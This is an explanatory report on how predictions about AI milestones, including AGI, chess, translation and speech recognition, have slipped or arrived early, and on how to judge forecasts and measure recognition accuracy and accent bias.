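# Predicted dates for AGI, driverless cars and perfect recognition: why many slip and some arrive early

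## What a predicted date says and how to tell whether it slipped

Since the 1950s, researchers, company founders and professional forecasters have named years by which artificial intelligence (AI) would win at chess, transcribe speech without error, drive a car with nobody watching, or do any work that a person can do. Many of those years passed without the predicted achievement. Other achievements, recently in mathematics and programming, came well before most forecasters expected. The widest disagreement now is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people think it has arrived, and others think it is decades away.

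A predicted date slips when the forecaster moves it later, or when it passes without the achievement. Testing the common conclusion from this history that AI dates always slip requires knowing what each forecaster committed to, and a year alone leaves most of that out.

### What a forecast needs besides a year

A checkable forecast has a milestone, which is the predicted achievement, a probability, and resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for deciding whether anyone has reached the milestone. "A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" has only a milestone and a year. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, judges converse by text with machines and with people, and a machine passes if the judges cannot reliably tell it from a person. Turing did not say how long the conversations should last or how skilled the judges should be.

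In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test before the end of 2029, and the two had to settle what would count as passing. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in all. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. A committee with one member from each side and a third in the middle writes the detailed procedures.

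The bet's rules don't give a probability. Barnett (2020) later posed the bet to the members of Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. They have since put the chance of a pass at 85%.

These details matter because a machine may pass an easier version of the test first. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave judges five minutes to chat with a person and a program at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time. According to Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026), the newer GPT-5 has also passed a version. So a machine passed the Turing test four years before Kurzweil's date if five minutes is enough, but none has passed it yet if the test must last two hours.

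AGI predictions are harder to judge, because most people who date AGI give no criteria for it. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that at the same briefing he conceded that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing" and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept." The outside researchers in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* doubted that the model's test scores amounted to general intelligence. A prediction of AGI for 2026 that gave no criteria therefore can't be judged right or wrong. By contrast, Metaculus could easily settle whether OpenAI would *claim* that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release (it did not), since anyone can check whether a company has made a claim.

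The predicted date also depends on the criteria. Metaculus runs two questions on general AI. The weaker one requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, solve pronoun puzzles, do the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and explore an old video game. The stronger one requires, among other things, passing a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the stronger question. In 2026 the Metaculus forecasters' middle estimate was September 2027 for the weaker system and November 2030 for the stronger, though a headline could call either one AGI.

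Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, point out that a forecasting site has to choose conditions concrete enough to verify. Such conditions are narrower than a broad definition of AGI and so easier to meet. Dates from these sites therefore probably run earlier than dates from surveys with a broader definition, even if the two groups of forecasters agree about the technology.

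### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even a well-defined milestone can have several dates. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability arrives once some system can do the task, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when the capability is in widely used products or part of people's daily work. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure.

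Suppose someone predicted in 2020 that AI would translate contracts by 2025. In 2025 a program matches sworn translators in a blind comparison, but the courts keep requiring a human translator's stamp until 2032. The prediction was on time if it meant capability and seven years too early if it meant deployment. Its wording allows both readings, so the forecaster's supporters and critics will each choose the one that suits them. A fall in the number of translators the country employs would be a separate event with its own date, and it may never happen.

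In a higher-stakes example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" could both be correct. They add that computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will arrive, while economists forecast the transformation it brings, so some of their disagreements over timing are about different events.

Careful criteria specify which stage counts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI forecasts, published the terms of a bet on whether AI will be able to do a set of tasks by the end of 2027. The judges must decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, for instance a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A feasible task counts even if nobody has built a system for it because there is no money in it. The bet is therefore about capability, and a lack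 of products on sale in 2027 would not be evidence against it. Public promises seldom include such a clause, and the omission matters a good deal for unsupervised driving, in which nobody in the car has to watch the system.

### Median and modal year

Few forecasters believe in a single year. They spread their belief over many, and then somebody asks them for one number. Take an invented forecaster who, at the start of 2026, holds these views about a milestone:

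| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12% | 12% |
| 2027 | 24% | 36% |
| 2028 | 18% | 54% |
| 2029 | 12% | 66% |
| 2030 | 8% | 74% |
| 2031–2035 | 14% | 88% |
| Later or never | 12% | |

The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of reaching the milestone, falls in 2028, around October if the chance is spread evenly over the year. The forecaster could honestly give either year as a report of the same belief. The forecaster also gives a 64% chance that the milestone will not have been reached by the end of 2027.

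The two numbers differ because the distribution is lopsided, since nothing can arrive earlier than today but it can arrive very late. On the stronger AGI question on Metaculus, forecasters put a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036, with the median in November 2030. The first date is about two years and seven months before the median, and the second is nearly six years after it. An average falls later than the median. Manifold displays an expected year of 2036 for the same criteria, though its different crowd may account for some of the gap.

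Confusing the median with the mode has already led to bad news coverage. *AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI begins to automate AI research in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at the launch that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median from 2027 to 2028, but the story stayed in 2027 because that was still his modal prediction. Eli Lifland, a co-author, similarly said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the whole team thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, or close to it. Several newspapers later compared the old modal year with a newer median or a similar middle estimate and reported the difference as a delay, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

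The invented forecaster can show how large that error gets. If two years pass without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, the rows for 2026 and 2027 drop out of the table, leaving 64 points of probability. Half of that is 32, and 2028 and 2029 account for 30, so the new median falls a quarter of the way through 2030. The median has moved by about a year and a half, but a newspaper that compares "2027" with "2030" will report a slip of three years.

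### The slip ratio

That example contains a second surprise. The forecaster's date moved by a year and a half although the forecaster did not change their mind about anything. To judge such movements one needs to set them against the time that has passed, and for this purpose the report uses a measure of its own, the slip ratio:

slip ratio = (new predicted date − old predicted date) ÷ (years between the two forecasts)

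If someone predicts in 2000 that a milestone will come in 2010, and in 2005 that it will come in 2015, the predicted date has moved five years later in five years. The ratio of the shift to the time elapsed is 1, and the milestone is still ten years away. If someone else predicts 2060 in 2015 and 2040 in 2025, the date has moved 20 years earlier in ten years, so the ratio is −2. If the date doesn't change, the ratio is 0.

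When the slip ratio is between 0 and 1, the milestone gets closer by less than a year each year. If a forecast puts it *g* years away and the ratio *s* stays constant, the wait is *g* ÷ (1 − *s*) years. At a ratio of 0.5, for example, a ten-year forecast becomes a twenty-year wait. At a ratio of 1 the wait never ends, and above 1 the milestone gets further away.

The invented forecaster's median moved about a year and a half later over two years, a ratio of about 0.74. The measure has a real limitation. While a milestone remains unmet, the passing of time alone can push a median later but never earlier, so a positive ratio is weak evidence that the original forecast was rash. A ratio of 0 is more informative than it looks, because it means good news has cancelled the effect of waiting, and a negative ratio means good news has more than cancelled it. The measure can also miss forecasts that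 proved too cautious, since nobody revises a date for something that has already happened.

The two predictions must cover the same milestone under the same criteria, use the same statistic (median or mode), and come from the same forecaster or a similar group. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of AI and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. Those predictions came from many people, so they don't show that individual forecasters moved their dates at a ratio of 1. Short intervals can also give absurd ratios. A forecaster who adds six months to a date after two months has a ratio of 3. A promise that its maker never revised has no ratio, so one can only record whether it came true and, if late, by how much.

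### Why lists of failed predictions prove little

A list of famous predictions can exaggerate how often AI dates slip. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and counted four as misses, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one success was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site says it logs "the loudest public predictions," which tend to be bold. Six more entries were still open, and the forecasts that settle first are mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

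Lists of missed deadlines leave out forecasts that were too cautious. If an expert said in 2015 that no program would manage some task before 2040, and a program managed it in 2025, the expert was wrong by fifteen years, but the forecast wouldn't count as a missed deadline. The forum post *Futurism's Track Record* describes two opposite errors: educated opinion badly underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility better but are often too optimistic about dates. These are one reader's impressions rather than a count. If they are roughly right, lists of missed deadlines include the futurists' errors but omit other people's underestimates of what is feasible.

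Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the original texts of old AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He found that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real, but that people often exaggerate what some of the best-known predictions implied and pay less attention to sober ones from the same years. In 1960 the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider expected people and computers to think in partnership for a period before machines could do much of the thinking alone, and he allowed that this period might last 10 years or 500. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years.

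Even a large collection of forecasts can also contain far fewer independent opinions than entries. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one well-known set came from only three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people whom the interviewer Alexander Kruel had approached in 2011 and 2012.

One remedy is to choose the forecasters before checking how their predictions turned out. The programmer Dan Luu chose his from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, worked with the firm Arb Research to study a few past futurists who had predicted things resembling advances in AI. This is a clear improvement, but fame still affects who is chosen. People enter a list of well-known futurists partly because they made striking predictions, and perhaps partly because some of those predictions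 came true, so it is hard to tell whether the sample favors accurate or inaccurate forecasters. Karnofsky's main finding from earlier searches for systematic evidence was that the record is hard to judge.

The cases in this report are also a selected group. Each is a prominent forecast with a date and either an outcome or a record of revisions. The report leaves out obscure and vague forecasts, so the share of misses among these cases is not an estimate of how often AI forecasts fail. It does include forecasts of things that arrived earlier than predicted, which a list of broken promises would have left out.

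## The promises of the first AI researchers, 1954 to 1973

### Translation in three to five years

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a typist who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the demonstration, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation in important areas of several languages might well be "an accomplished fact," according to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954). He also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. In the *New York Times*, Plumb (1954) reported more boldly that IBM would build a special translating machine within three to five years, and that the Georgetown scholars expected to have finished the "literary" side by then.

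The program had a dictionary of 250 words and word endings. Each entry had at most two English equivalents and some number codes, and six rules acted on the codes. The Russian for "major general" has the words in reverse order, so the dictionary gave *gyeneral* the code 21 and *mayor* the code 110. Whenever the program reached a 110, it looked back for a 21 and swapped the two words if it found one.

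The 1954 Georgetown-IBM program could translate more than sixty sentences because the team had chosen them. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, examined the surviving codes and found that most of the chemistry sentences were a few fixed patterns with different nouns in the slots. The team had written special dictionary entries for the livelier sentences on law and politics, which the reporters preferred. The set included no questions, negatives or compound sentences. A bigger dictionary would not have turned the program into a general translator. The Georgetown group seems to have agreed, since after it won proper funding in 1956, it studied the 1954 codes for a few months and dropped them.

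### Ten years to a chess champion

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the most quoted predictions of the period in a banquet speech that Simon delivered to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. The speech was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes its four predictions in full. Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition," would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem," and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that within the same ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, "or of qualitative statements."

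The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Simon and Newell had expected to achieve this with heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to pick out a few promising moves. Their own program, written with Cliff Shaw, tried to imitate human masters and needed more than an hour per move, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. Deep Blue checked around 200 million positions a second on special chips, which no human does, although human experts had helped to tune its scoring of positions. Many early researchers had believed that whoever understood great chess would understand human thought in general, but Deep Blue won without providing that understanding.

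The theorem prediction is harder to date. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, but people had supplied the conjecture and its importance is debatable. On a strict reading, the prediction was not fulfilled until the 2020s. Nobody can settle the music prediction, because it did not specify which critics counted. The psychology prediction is almost unfalsifiable, because a theory written in ordinary words is a qualitative statement.

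Simon never disowned any of his predictions. When the philosopher William Rapaport asked him for the reference, in an email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

### Any work a man can do

Simon also wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Writers often date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser traced it to a 1960 essay. In the surrounding passage, Simon distinguished what machines could technically do from what it would be economical to have them do, and he expected people to keep jobs involving rough physical surroundings, some kinds of open-ended problem solving and face-to-face service. His employment forecast was rather good, but no machine of 1980 came close to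 the capability he predicted.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm." That quotation is genuine, but a more extreme one, from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine by Brad Darrach, is doubtful. In it, Minsky promises "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald," misspells the name of the robot it is about, and claims that the robot could roam the moon for months when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent time with Darrach said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky later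 said that his view at the time was closer to a remark by John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system would take "four to four hundred years" of hard work, though the earliest record of Minsky quoting that remark dates from 1981. The *Life* quotation shouldn't count as a failed prediction, and the 1967 quotation is enough to show that Minsky was too optimistic.

The table gives the delays as of December 2026, taking a generation as 25 to 30 years.

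| Prediction | Due | Reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation in important areas (Dostert, 1954) | 1957–1959 | Not by 1966 | At least 7 years |
| Chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | 1997 | 29½ years |
| Important new theorem (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | 1996 or the 2020s | 29 years or more than 50 |
| Any human work (Simon, 1960) | 1980 | Not yet | 46 years so far |
| Most of the intellect (Minsky, 1967) | 1992–1997 | Disputed | About 30 years or more |

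The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecast in public, so its slip ratio can be calculated. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. In 1970 he estimated that an "ultraintelligent machine" would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years. The date moved 16 years in eight years, a slip ratio of 2. If anything, this understates the slip, because the machine would have to exist before the explosion it causes.

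### What the researchers had seen

These researchers based their predictions on real programs. By 1957, one program could learn to tell a handwritten O from an A, another found proofs in logic, a third designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and a computer in Illinois had composed counterpoint. Nothing of the kind had existed a decade earlier, so a computer chess champion in another ten years seemed a modest extrapolation.

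However, all of these programs worked in very small worlds, and researchers met two problems when they tried to enlarge them. The first was that the number of possibilities multiplies with every added step. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 1,000<sup>40</sup>, or 10<sup>120</sup>. If a program checks every line, a computer a thousand times faster lets it look only one move further ahead for each side. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion, and it affects proofs and plans as much as games. A program can solve a small problem by trying nearly everything, so its success is weak evidence that it can solve a problem twice as long.

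The other was everyday knowledge. In 1954 one newspaper reported that the translator would eventually cope with a sentence about a woman who taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework. Readers know that planes park on aprons, so "housework" doesn't mislead them into thinking of the kitchen kind, but a dictionary with number codes contains no such information. A decade later, programs translating a Russian article about space biology turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets" and cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics." The Russian words allow both readings, and only someone who knows what biologists do can tell that the article means cells rather than cages.

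Giving a program more facts, the obvious fix for its lack of knowledge, made the combinatorial explosion worse, because the number of ways to combine facts grows much faster than the number of facts.

### ALPAC and Lighthill

The mistranslations come from the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, ALPAC (1966). The US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had paid for about a decade of translation research and wanted to know what it had achieved. The committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text "and none is in immediate prospect." When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output in 1962, people had to correct it, and the process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In tests on physics papers, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower than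 readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

ALPAC also pointed out that the 1954 sentences read better than the 1964 output, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging." Hutchins thinks the comparison is invalid because the 1954 system was built around the sentences in its demonstration, while the later systems had to translate new text. He is right that the comparison doesn't measure progress, but the quality of the 1954 sentences explains fairly well why sensible people believed machine translation was three to five years away.

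The committee's second argument was about demand, which would have been low in Washington even for a decent program. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that the committee found more translators than work: one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Enthusiasm had faded too, and Nelson (1967), reporting on the committee for *Science*, wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose." Hutchins adds that people exaggerate how suddenly the funding ended. The Georgetown project had received none since 1963, three other universities had stopped before the report appeared, and the University of Texas continued until 1975. He also puts spending on the field nearer $12 or 13 million than the famous $20 million, which includes computer equipment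 and unrelated linguistics.

Britain's review covered AI as a whole. The Science Research Council had helped to pay for a large AI department at Edinburgh in the 1960s, but by the early 1970s it worried that the promised results weren't coming, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view. He spent two months reading and corresponding, and the council published his survey with replies from researchers as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

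Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them, which was mostly work on robots and general problem solving. He thought the automation and the brain models had produced respectable if disappointing work, and that the bridge had failed. His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. He noted that programs succeeded only when programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject, which was discouraging for anyone hoping for general methods. After 25 years, the best chess programs played like English county club players. Yet "able and respected scientists" were still writing to him that human-scale, all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s.

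Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected in the same volume that the so-called bridge was basic research into how intelligent behavior is possible at all, with aims of its own. On this view, Lighthill had judged a young science by its usefulness to neighboring fields. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the predicted dates any more accurate. The council lost confidence anyway, and Britain started no major new AI program for almost a decade. Funding returned sooner in America, attracted by "expert systems" that captured a specialist's knowledge of one narrow task. Lighthill had said that more or less this kind of work would succeed.

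### Dreyfus and the opposite mistake

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a broader case against the field in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He mocked the chess prediction, noting that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He argued that strong players see at once which part of the board matters, and that a program that searches through alternative moves has no substitute for this ability. MacHack, a program written at MIT, beat Dreyfus in 1967, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching through alternative moves.

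Dreyfus later insisted that he had only described the programs of 1965, which was true in a narrow sense. But his argument implied a limit on how well computers could play chess, and no such limit existed. He was right about how people play, but he wrongly inferred that a machine had to play the same way. Muehlhauser, who rates the 1965 report highly and finds its criticisms largely correct, notes that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the day. That habit may have encouraged the error. Lighthill made a similar mistake when he doubted that translation programs would ever be versatile enough to sell.

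### How widespread the optimism was

Muehlhauser wanted to know whether this history should make people discount today's forecasts. He checked the original texts, read or skimmed several histories of AI, and asked what he would have believed at the time. He admits that his answer is a guess. If he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to optimists, he thinks he might well have shared their optimism, but after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with the doubters.

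Some of their contemporaries were doubtful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future" and might never come up. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired ALPAC, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" The computer scientists Donald Michie polled in 1972 were similarly divided.

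Most early AI papers contain no forecast of human-level machines, and only five of the 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted came from the first AI scientists before 1971. Most researchers may have shared the optimism and seen no need to write it down, or the skeptics may have had less reason to publish. It isn't clear from the evidence which explanation is right, but several of the field's leaders were badly overconfident. They probably included McCarthy, who reportedly founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Because leaders attract funding and press coverage, their optimism had consequences even if their colleagues didn't share it.

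The evidence is weaker for the claim that the field was *always* overconfident. The collection contains only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from trends in computing power. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, and senior researchers warned their colleagues at a 1984 panel that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter."

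## Perfect recognition of speech, images and faces

Speech recognition researchers have had an agreed way to measure how far they are from their goal for decades, which the first AI researchers lacked. We can therefore see how far off forecasts about speech recognition were by comparing them with measurements.

### Counting the wrong words

The measure is the word error rate: the words that a system wrongly inserts, drops or replaces, divided by the words actually spoken.

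word error rate = (inserted + dropped + replaced) ÷ words spoken

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a speech recognition error. A speaker with an Indian accent read out "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys," and OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 transcribed it as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens." Whisper got three of the seven words right, replaced the other four and added two. That is six errors for seven spoken words, a word error rate of 86%.

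The rate can exceed 100%. The same model transcribed a ten-word sentence about an unpopular officer as "the 1st day of" repeated three times, which is twelve wrong words for ten spoken. The measure also treats all errors alike. Another model scored 12.5% on an eight-word sentence for adding "the" before "carnations", though this would not have misled any reader.

The best-known test of speech recognition uses Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* reports a word error rate of 43% for a strong system in 1995 (on an earlier test than the later figures), 19.3% for the best system in 2000, and 8.0% for IBM's own system in 2015. Progress stalled at around 15% in the mid-2000s.

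### Gates, Kurzweil and the specialists

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, predicted good speech recognition for most of his career. In January 1987 he told the magazine *OMNI* that voice recognition would be highly advanced by 2007, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *1987 Predictions From Bill Gates*. In October 1997 he again expected it by 2007, saying that within ten years "we will have perfected speech recognition and speech output well enough" to make them a standard part of the interface (quoted in Schreiber, 2006, *Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition*). Moore's online timeline of the field, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, records two later forecasts by Gates, and several by Ray Kurzweil and by Xuedong Huang, then Microsoft's chief speech scientist.

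| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, 1997: good enough to be a standard part of the interface | 2007 | Built into Windows Vista in January 2007, but with about 15% errors on telephone calls in the best research systems |
| Kurzweil, 1999: most text created by dictation | 2009 | Not reached |
| Kurzweil, 1999: translating telephones in common use | 2009 | Skype Translator went live in December 2014 |
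| Gates, 2004: speech "in every device" | 2014 | In many phones, but not in every device |
| Gates, 2008: more internet searches by speech than by typing | 2013 | Not reached |
| Huang, 2016: close to parity with people within three years | 2019 | Microsoft announced parity nine months later |

Gates's 1997 forecast is less of a failure than people claim, because he had qualified "perfected" with "well enough," and Microsoft shipped speech recognition with Windows in the year he had named. The software didn't work very well, though. At a demonstration in July 2006, it turned "Dear Mom" into "Dear Aunt, let's set so double the killer delete select all," and attempts to delete the mistake made it worse. We can't calculate a slip ratio for Gates because he changed the milestone each time, from quality to availability to share of use.

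The specialists' forecasts are better suited to that calculation because they answered the same question five times. Every six years from 1997, the organizers of a speech recognition workshop asked attendees when various things would happen, including when a machine would equal the average human transcriber. Moore and Marxer (2023) compiled the answers in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*.

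| Survey | Respondents | Median date for equaling a transcriber | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 9% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 19% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 19% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 4% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 0% |

Between 1997 and 2003, the experts' median predicted date moved ten years later, a slip ratio of about 1.7. It slipped again by 2009, at a ratio of 0.8, and then moved earlier, at −0.8. Over the full 24 years the ratio is 0.4, though the 2021 figure comes from only 21 people. The date stopped receding once neural networks with many layers restarted progress in the field.

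These researchers were much more cautious than Kurzweil. In 2003, 47% of them thought that most text would never be dictated, and those who answered in 2021 gave 2050 as the date. The organizers found the 1997 results so gloomy that they agreed not to publish them, in case funding agencies took notice. But the researchers could be too cautious. In 2003, 41% said that the field would never completely abandon hidden Markov models, the statistical method that nearly all recognizers then used. In 2021 nobody said this, and the median date for abandoning them was 2025.

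The last median in the table is the oddest. In 2021, the median respondent still expected machines to take nine more years to match a human transcriber, although Microsoft had announced in 2016 that its system already did.

### Human parity on the telephone

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) tested their system on two sets of calls, one from Switchboard and one from CallHome, that the US standards institute NIST had released in 2000. The CallHome calls are between friends and relatives, who talk more loosely than the Switchboard callers. The system combined several neural networks trained on about 2,000 hours of recorded calls. Other networks, trained on text, then rescored up to 500 candidate transcripts of each utterance for how plausible they were as English, and a weighted vote merged the outputs.

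To get a human score, the team used a service that already transcribed Microsoft's recordings every week. One week they added the test calls to the recordings without telling anyone. One transcriber typed each call from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected it. The transcribers heard the same short clips as the machine, one side of the conversation at a time.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
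|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Each test has about 21,000 words, and the machine made roughly 20 fewer errors than the human transcribers on Switchboard, so "parity" is a fair description. The comparison is also stronger because the transcribers didn't know they were being tested and worked as usual. Until then, researchers had usually quoted a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues could trace that figure only to a "personal communication."

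The human baseline is weak because it came from an ordinary day's work. IBM doubted the result and hired the transcription company Appen to measure human error again. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes a slower procedure. Three experienced transcribers played each recording three or four times and took 12 to 14 hours per hour of speech, and a fourth checked their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, which contains calls between strangers, and 6.8% on CallHome, which contains calls between friends. The machines were close to that standard on Switchboard but far from it on CallHome, where Saon and colleagues called parity "a distant dream."

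They also found that 36 of the 40 people in the Switchboard test appeared in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations, so the systems had already been trained on their voices. This overlap and the fact that nearly all the training calls were between strangers probably explain part of the difference between the two tests.

In August 2017 Microsoft reached a 5.1% word error rate on the Switchboard test, equaling IBM's best human transcriber. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) conceded that human performance is a range that depends on how much effort people make. They evaluated the new system only on Switchboard and left out the CallHome test.

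For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues paid a linguist to listen to the Switchboard test again and correct the official transcripts. Most of the changes concerned contractions, because a script supplied with the test had expanded every "I'm" into "I am" whatever the speaker had said. With the new transcripts and no other change, the error rate of IBM's latest research system fell from 4.4% to 2.7%, so more than a third of its apparent errors had been mistakes in the transcripts. Fairer scoring of "uh-huh" and similar noises brought the rate down to 2.3%, while the best of four commercial transcription services had an error rate of 4.3%. By then a machine was clearly better than paid professionals at transcribing this one kind of call.

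### The speakers the test left out

A low error rate on Switchboard shows how well a system transcribes Americans on the telephone, each recorded on a separate channel. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested five commercial systems on interviews with Black and white speakers from five US cities, matched by age and gender. The systems got 35% of words wrong for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The gap was equally large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests the systems had trouble with pronunciation rather than vocabulary. At least half the words were wrong in more than 20% of the Black speakers' samples, compared with fewer than 2% of the white speakers' samples, according to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*.

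Recognition has improved a great deal since those systems. In 2026, Ginjala and colleagues tested nine freely available models that have error rates between 1.5% and 3.5% on LibriSpeech, a standard set of clearly read audiobooks. On recordings of Americans who all read from the same prompts, all nine models had their highest error rate for Black speakers. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, made 8.5% errors for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. This was the lowest error rate for Black speakers of any model, but also the widest relative gap between the two groups, because the model had improved even more for white speakers. An older system had a much narrower relative gap but got 42% of Black speakers' words wrong.

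The difference between the 8.5% and the 35% of 2020 doesn't measure progress, because speech read from a prompt is much easier to transcribe than conversation. On conversational African American English, *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports error rates from 28.5% to 56.4% for five systems. All five are small or old, so the best current models would presumably do better. But the problem still occurs now that the technology is used in hospitals and homes. *Beyond Time Saved*, a comment on using AI to write nurses' notes, cites an evaluation in which four systems all did worse for Black patients than for white ones.

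Newer speech recognition models aren't always better with accents. On Indian-accented English, the medium-sized version of Whisper had an error rate of 13.2%, while the larger, later version had 19.0%. Half of the larger model's errors were insertions, many of them repeated text or invented phrases. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had error rates between 4.4% and 8.0% on all six accents tested.

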